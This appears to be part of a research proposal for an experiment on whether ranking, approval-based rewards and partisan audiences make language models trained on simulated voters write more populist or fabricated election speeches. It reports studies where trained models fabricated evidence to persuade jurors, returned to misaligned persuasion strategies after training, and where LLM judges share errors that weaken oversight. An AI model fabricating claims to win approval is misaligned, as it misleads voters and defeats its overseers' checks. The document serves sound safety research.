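None of the training studies described so far varies ranking, approval and audience separately. The experiment proposed here would do so using El and Zou's election task, which already has prompts, candidates and baseline rates. Researchers have run close versions of some of its arms, but not alongside the arms needed to show what caused the result.

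### Eight arms

The experiment has eight arms, one for each combination of two kinds of reward, two questions for the voters and two audiences. In every arm, a model writes four speeches for each of 1,024 candidates, twenty simulated voters judge each speech, and the model trains on one of the four. This cycle runs three times, which gives a rival time to respond.

- Absolute or relative reward: With an absolute reward, each voter reads one speech alone and answers yes or no. The score is the share who say yes, and the model trains on its highest-scoring draft. With a relative reward, each voter compares the speech with a rival's, and the model trains on a draft that won a majority. The rival is a second copy of the model, which trains under the same rule. A coin flip settles ties.
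- Approval or accuracy: Voters say either whether they would back the candidate or whether the biography supports the speech. With a relative reward, they pick either the candidate they prefer or the speech that is more faithful to its own biography.
- Mixed or partisan audience: The mixed audience has six supporters of the candidate's party, six of the other party and eight unaligned voters. The partisan audience has fourteen supporters and six unaligned voters. If these groups choose an extreme speech over a moderate one as often as in the earlier example, it gets 44% of the mixed vote and 73.5% of the partisan vote.

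The two rivals write for candidates of the same party, as in a primary election. If the candidates belonged to different parties, most partisans would vote for their own party's candidate whatever the speeches said, and the model would learn little from the result.

Voters judge accuracy because using a fact-checker instead would remove the audience's influence from the accuracy arms. Voters in all eight arms see the biography. If only those judging accuracy saw it, the two groups would differ in what they know as well as in the question they answer.

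### What published work has covered

| Reward | Closest published work | Main difference from the proposed arms |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute, approval | Wei and colleagues; Eshuijs and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | No matching arm with a rival |
| Relative, approval | El and Zou | The only rival in training was the model's other draft, and the voters had no stated politics |
| Absolute, accuracy | Wei and colleagues' penalty runs | The reward still paid for persuasion |
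| Relative, accuracy | Ma and colleagues' debates with a fair judge | Prompts only, no training |

The arms that reward absolute approval have the most evidence behind them, including evidence on how the audience affects the results. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutor models on either a neutral juror, who began 50% convinced of guilt, or a stubborn one, who began at 10%. After training, their smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials with the neutral juror and in nearly all trials with the stubborn one. A hard-to-persuade audience can therefore increase fabrication even when the model has no rival.

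The researchers' penalty runs only partly cover the absolute accuracy arms. They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned strategy that a judge found, such as fabrication or threats. This cut these strategies by more than half in both models. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, and distortions of the evidence were harder to remove. A reward for accuracy alone might do better or worse.

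No study in the table trains a model against a rival for a partisan audience, or trains one to beat a rival on accuracy.

### Controls

The most important control is a model trained on drafts chosen by coin flip. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Without the random-reward runs, the researchers might have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

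Researchers disagree about why random rewards sometimes improve a model's reasoning. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another explanation is clipping, which limits how far each reinforcement-learning update can change a model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes conflicting results, including cases where random rewards made reasoning worse. Rejection fine-tuning has no clipping, so the arm trained with random rewards might behave differently.

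El and Zou's Qwen and Llama models would each need a random arm, because even two versions of the same model can respond differently to random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) learned from the same answers and the same random rewards. One gained more on average, and its results varied more.

The random arm also shows whether a gap between the approval and accuracy arms arises because rewarding approval does harm or because rewarding accuracy helps. The two effects can differ in size. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested customer-service models whose employer would profit from denying customers what they were owed. Training for honesty reduced deception, but no reward that favoured the business increased it by more than chance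 could explain.

A model trained on random samples of its own writing may hardly change, whereas one trained on popular drafts might change a lot. For a second baseline, another language model rewords randomly chosen drafts only for clarity, and the first model trains on the results. This changes the first model's style without giving it the voters' preferences. The rewording could introduce errors, so experimenters should discard any rewrite that adds a claim.

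Two more arms, one with the mixed audience and one with the partisan audience, replace the learning rival with a fixed, untrained copy of the model. Voters judge approval in both. If drift is the same against fixed and learning rivals, having to win is enough to explain it. If drift keeps growing only when the rival also learns, that would be evidence of a race between the models.

The last training control hides the biography from the mixed audience while the two models compete for approval. This connects the experiment to El and Zou's and shows whether better-informed voters reduce fabrication.

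Testing the survival rule needs no extra training. Experimenters can give every finished model the same approval target, then repeat the test with an added sentence saying calmly that a writer who misses the target will be replaced. Keeping the target in both prompts separates its effect from that of the threat, as in Sakib and colleagues' matched experiment. Removing models during training would be a different treatment because it would select among models as well as among drafts.

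### Keeping the arms comparable

Every arm should train on the same number of drafts about the same candidates, because the amount of training can itself change behavior. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulated community where agents could report one another. Badly behaved agents filed more false reports after fine-tuning on 20,000 examples than on 1,000, while increasing the number of agents from 16 to 64 made no significant difference. If the competitive arm received more training data, an experimenter could easily mistake the effect of the extra training for an effect of competition.

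Equal amounts of data do not guarantee equal change in the models. A common measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π₀ is the original model and π the trained one, then

KL = average of log [π(m | x) / π₀(m | x)]

The average is over messages m written by the trained model. KL is zero if training changed nothing. If the trained model is twice as likely as the original to write each of those messages, KL is log 2, or about 0.69. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the gap between a proxy and the real goal widens as training optimizes the proxy more strongly. An arm that changes the model more could therefore drift more for that reason alone.

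The absolute and relative rewards would probably not push equally hard. Suppose a model learns to reproduce the kept drafts exactly. Keeping the highest-scoring of four drafts gives a KL of log 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 after one round, if no drafts tie. With a relative reward, the result depends on how often the drafts beat the rival. If a share v of drafts win, then W = 1 − (1 − v)⁴ of the kept drafts are winners, and

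KL = W log(W/v) + (1 − W) log[(1 − W)/(1 − v)]

| Drafts that beat the rival | KL after one round |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

A model that nearly always wins or loses learns little from the votes. The relative arm could then look safer than the absolute arm simply because its model had changed less. This is especially a problem with a fixed rival, which the model may soon beat nearly every time.

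Experimenters can save each model several times during training, measure its KL divergence from the starting model on the same prompts, and compare the arms at equal divergence. They should also compare the arms after equal amounts of training, because ranking may change a model faster, and comparing only at equal divergence would hide that part of its effect.

Noise in the reward may also make an arm drift less, because more random votes make it more like the coin-flip control. To measure the noise, experimenters could have new voters judge the same drafts and count how often training would keep the same one. If that happens less often in one arm, adding voters there should reduce the noise. In the relative arms, some voters may also favour whichever speech they read first. Gao and colleagues showed their ranking model each set of documents in five random orders and averaged the results,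 and the same method would work here.

Finally, the training prompt should be identical in every arm and should not mention a rival. A model that reads its opponent's speech gains new information as well as facing competition. A follow-up experiment could separate the two by showing models the same opposing speech in every arm but letting it affect the reward only in the competitive arms.

### Reading the results

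The table shows five possible patterns of results for one audience. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage-point change from the untrained model in the share of speeches with extreme content.

| Absolute, approval | Relative, approval | Absolute, accuracy | Relative, accuracy | Random drafts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 | 0 | Ranking causes drift, whatever the voters judge |
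| +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rewarding approval causes drift, with or without a rival |
| 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ranking causes drift only when voters reward approval |
| +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | Fine-tuning causes drift, whatever it rewards |
| +4 | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 | Rewarding accuracy prevents drift that fine-tuning would otherwise cause |

The random arm is needed to tell the second row from the last. Without it, experimenters would attribute the result to approval in both cases. If a pattern appears with the partisan audience but not the mixed one, the audience's preferences are part of the cause.

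Real results will probably be less tidy, and different harms may follow different patterns. Populism might match the second row while invented figures match the fourth. Experimenters should therefore fill in a separate table for each harm.

The experimenters also need to decide in advance whether to measure interactions in percentage points or ratios. Suppose ranking raises fabrication from 2% to 4% when voters judge accuracy and from 10% to 20% when they judge approval. In percentage points, the increase is five times as large in the second case. In ratios, there is no interaction, because ranking doubles the rate in both cases. Percentage points are more useful for counting how many voters would read a false speech, but ratios may be more useful for understanding how the model changed.

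### How many speeches each arm needs

The sample sizes below are new calculations from El and Zou's published rates. They use a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. If the two rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of messages needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Messages per arm |
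|---|---|
| Invented figures in Qwen's posts, 1.66% and 4.79% | about 500 |
| Populism in Qwen's speeches, 26.69% and 30.01% | about 2,900 |
| Invented figures in Qwen's speeches, 5.70% and 6.97% | about 5,800 |
| Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches, 2.28% and 2.60% | about 36,500 |

Their test sets of 1,024 items were large enough only for the first of these. With that many unpaired speeches, an experiment would detect the rise in populism less than 40% of the time.

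A four-arm experiment needs about twice as many messages per arm to detect an interaction as to detect a simple difference of the same size. An interaction is estimated from four rates instead of two, which doubles the sampling variance.

The eight-arm design partly makes up for this because every speech contributes to several comparisons. To detect effects of 3.3 points, like the rise in populism, it needs the following numbers of speeches.

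| Effect | Speeches per arm |
|---|---|
| Main effect of one feature | about 720 |
| Interaction between two features | about 2,900 |
| Interaction among all three features | about 11,600 |

Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many speeches. The three-way interaction would show, for example, whether combining ranking and approval is especially harmful with partisans. It would probably require too many speeches to be the main test unless the effect is much larger than 3.3 points.

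Pairing speeches by candidate would reduce the sample sizes needed. One biography in El and Zou's data describes a congressman who "stands ready to challenge the way things are done in Washington". A faithful speech about him may sound populist in any arm, while a speech about a quiet administrator may not. Comparing speeches about the same candidate removes this variation. If outcomes in two arms correlate at 0.3 within candidates, the number needed for the simple populism comparison falls by 30%, from 2,900 to about 2,000. A correlation of 0.5 would halve it. Pairing probably helps less with rare faults, which depend more on chance.

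Three speeches about each of 1,024 candidates would give 3,072 speeches, so researchers do not need 2,900 different candidates. Pairing would still remove the differences between candidates. But if the effect of training varied a lot between candidates, extra speeches about the same people would be less useful than speeches about new candidates.

Each arm needs more than one training run, because testing more speeches doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose repeated runs of the same arm, with different random seeds, produce populism rates with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms then has a standard error of at least 2.1 points. Detecting a 3.3-point difference requires a standard error of about 1.2 points. Six runs per arm, each tested on 1,024 speeches, would be about enough for a simple comparison or a two-way interaction.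 Two runs per arm would be about enough for a main effect, which averages over four arms on each side. Qwen's four trained versions in the original election task had populism rates within about a point of one another, so the true standard deviation may be smaller.

The experiment has thirteen training arms, including the controls, and five of them also train a rival. With six seeds and two starting models, it would require 216 trained models and 648 rounds of fine-tuning. At El and Zou's rate of one to two hours per run, this would take roughly 650 to 1,300 processor-hours, plus the time to write and judge the speeches. A smaller first experiment could use one starting model and two seeds to estimate the spread between runs.

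### Competition in the absolute arms

An absolute reward can unintentionally become competitive, as when readers have time for only one post. To avoid this, each voter should judge all the speeches and be free to approve every one. Each speech should be judged in a new conversation, because a voter who remembers the previous speech might grade the next one against it.

To test whether the reward stays absolute, experimenters can save some speeches from the first round and have voters score them again after the other speeches have become more persuasive. If the saved speeches receive lower approval the second time, voters are judging them relative to the other speeches, and the reward is no longer absolute.

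Choosing the best of four drafts also involves comparison, but only among the model's own drafts, and it happens in every arm. It therefore can't explain a difference between the absolute and relative arms, provided that both use the same number of drafts and the same selection strength.

### Judges that share the audience's tastes

The model that measures harm can make the same mistakes as the model that plays the voters. If both rate a false claim as plausible, the simulated voters approve the speech that contains it, and training makes such claims more common without the harm measure detecting them. The arms that reward approval would then look safer than they are.

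Wei and colleagues used one Qwen model both as the juror and as the judge of misaligned strategies. El and Zou used OpenAI models for both the voters and the probes. They acknowledge the related risk that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models give higher scores to models whose answers resemble their own, even after accounting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The second paper recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against known correct answers.

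Using many judges helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored shared errors.

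A harm judge from a different company is still worth having, but it may not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found shared errors across companies, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and decision models, a second type of judge.

A simple program could do much of the checking for invented figures by listing every number in a speech that does not appear in the biography. People could check the matches that depend on wording, such as "a dozen". A speech's style would not affect the program's results. People would still need to judge populism and misleading use of true facts.

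Human reviewers should check speeches from every arm, because a judge's error rate can change with the writing style. Suppose 5% of speeches in each of two arms contain a falsehood, and the judge catches 80% of these in both. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest speeches in one arm and 3% in the other, the measured rates will be 4.95% and 6.85%, though the true rates are equal. This 1.9-point gap is larger than the 1.3-point rise that El and Zou found in invented figures in Qwen's speeches after RFT. Detecting the difference between 1% and 3% false alarms, with the same test and power as above, would take about 765 honest speeches from each arm. El and Zou's check used ten negative examples per probe.

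The people and models judging harm should not know which arm produced a speech or see anything that reveals the answer. For example, Sakib and colleagues trained a small model to block harmful memes and report 97.5% accuracy, but the model's input included the label that defined which memes were harmful. They leave a test without that label to future work.

Judges should also see the speech outside the competition. Sakib and colleagues showed models 92 memes with no market or karma involved, and the models called 81 of them harmful. When models chose the same memes under pressure, their explanations mentioned a harm or risk for only 49.

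### When prompts and training give opposite answers

Experimenters could instead run the eight conditions as prompts, telling an untrained model how voters will judge its speech and whether it has a rival. This would take much less compute than training, but the results could point the other way. A prompted model's speech depends on its existing predictions about what wins, whereas training gradually replaces those predictions with the voters' actual choices. If a model wrongly predicts that a mixed audience will like populism, describing the contest could make its speeches more populist, while training on that audience's votes could make them less so.

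Training can also undo what a prompt achieves. Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable persuasion strategies. Before training, the definitions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. The models quickly returned to those strategies once training rewarded them for changing the juror's belief. Their written reasoning showed that they kept using the unacceptable strategies even though they could still identify them.

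Extra training to recognise falsehoods made Wei and colleagues' models nearly perfect at identifying fabricated evidence, but they used almost as many misaligned strategies as before. Experimenters therefore have to measure drift by examining the speeches a trained model writes, rather than by asking it about its own conduct.

A separate prompted version would also be useful, since many companies use models without further training. If ranking increased populism when the model was only prompted but not when it was trained, the likely cause would be what the model had already learned about elections. If ranking increased populism only in training, the votes would be the more likely cause, and a test based on prompts would have missed the problem.
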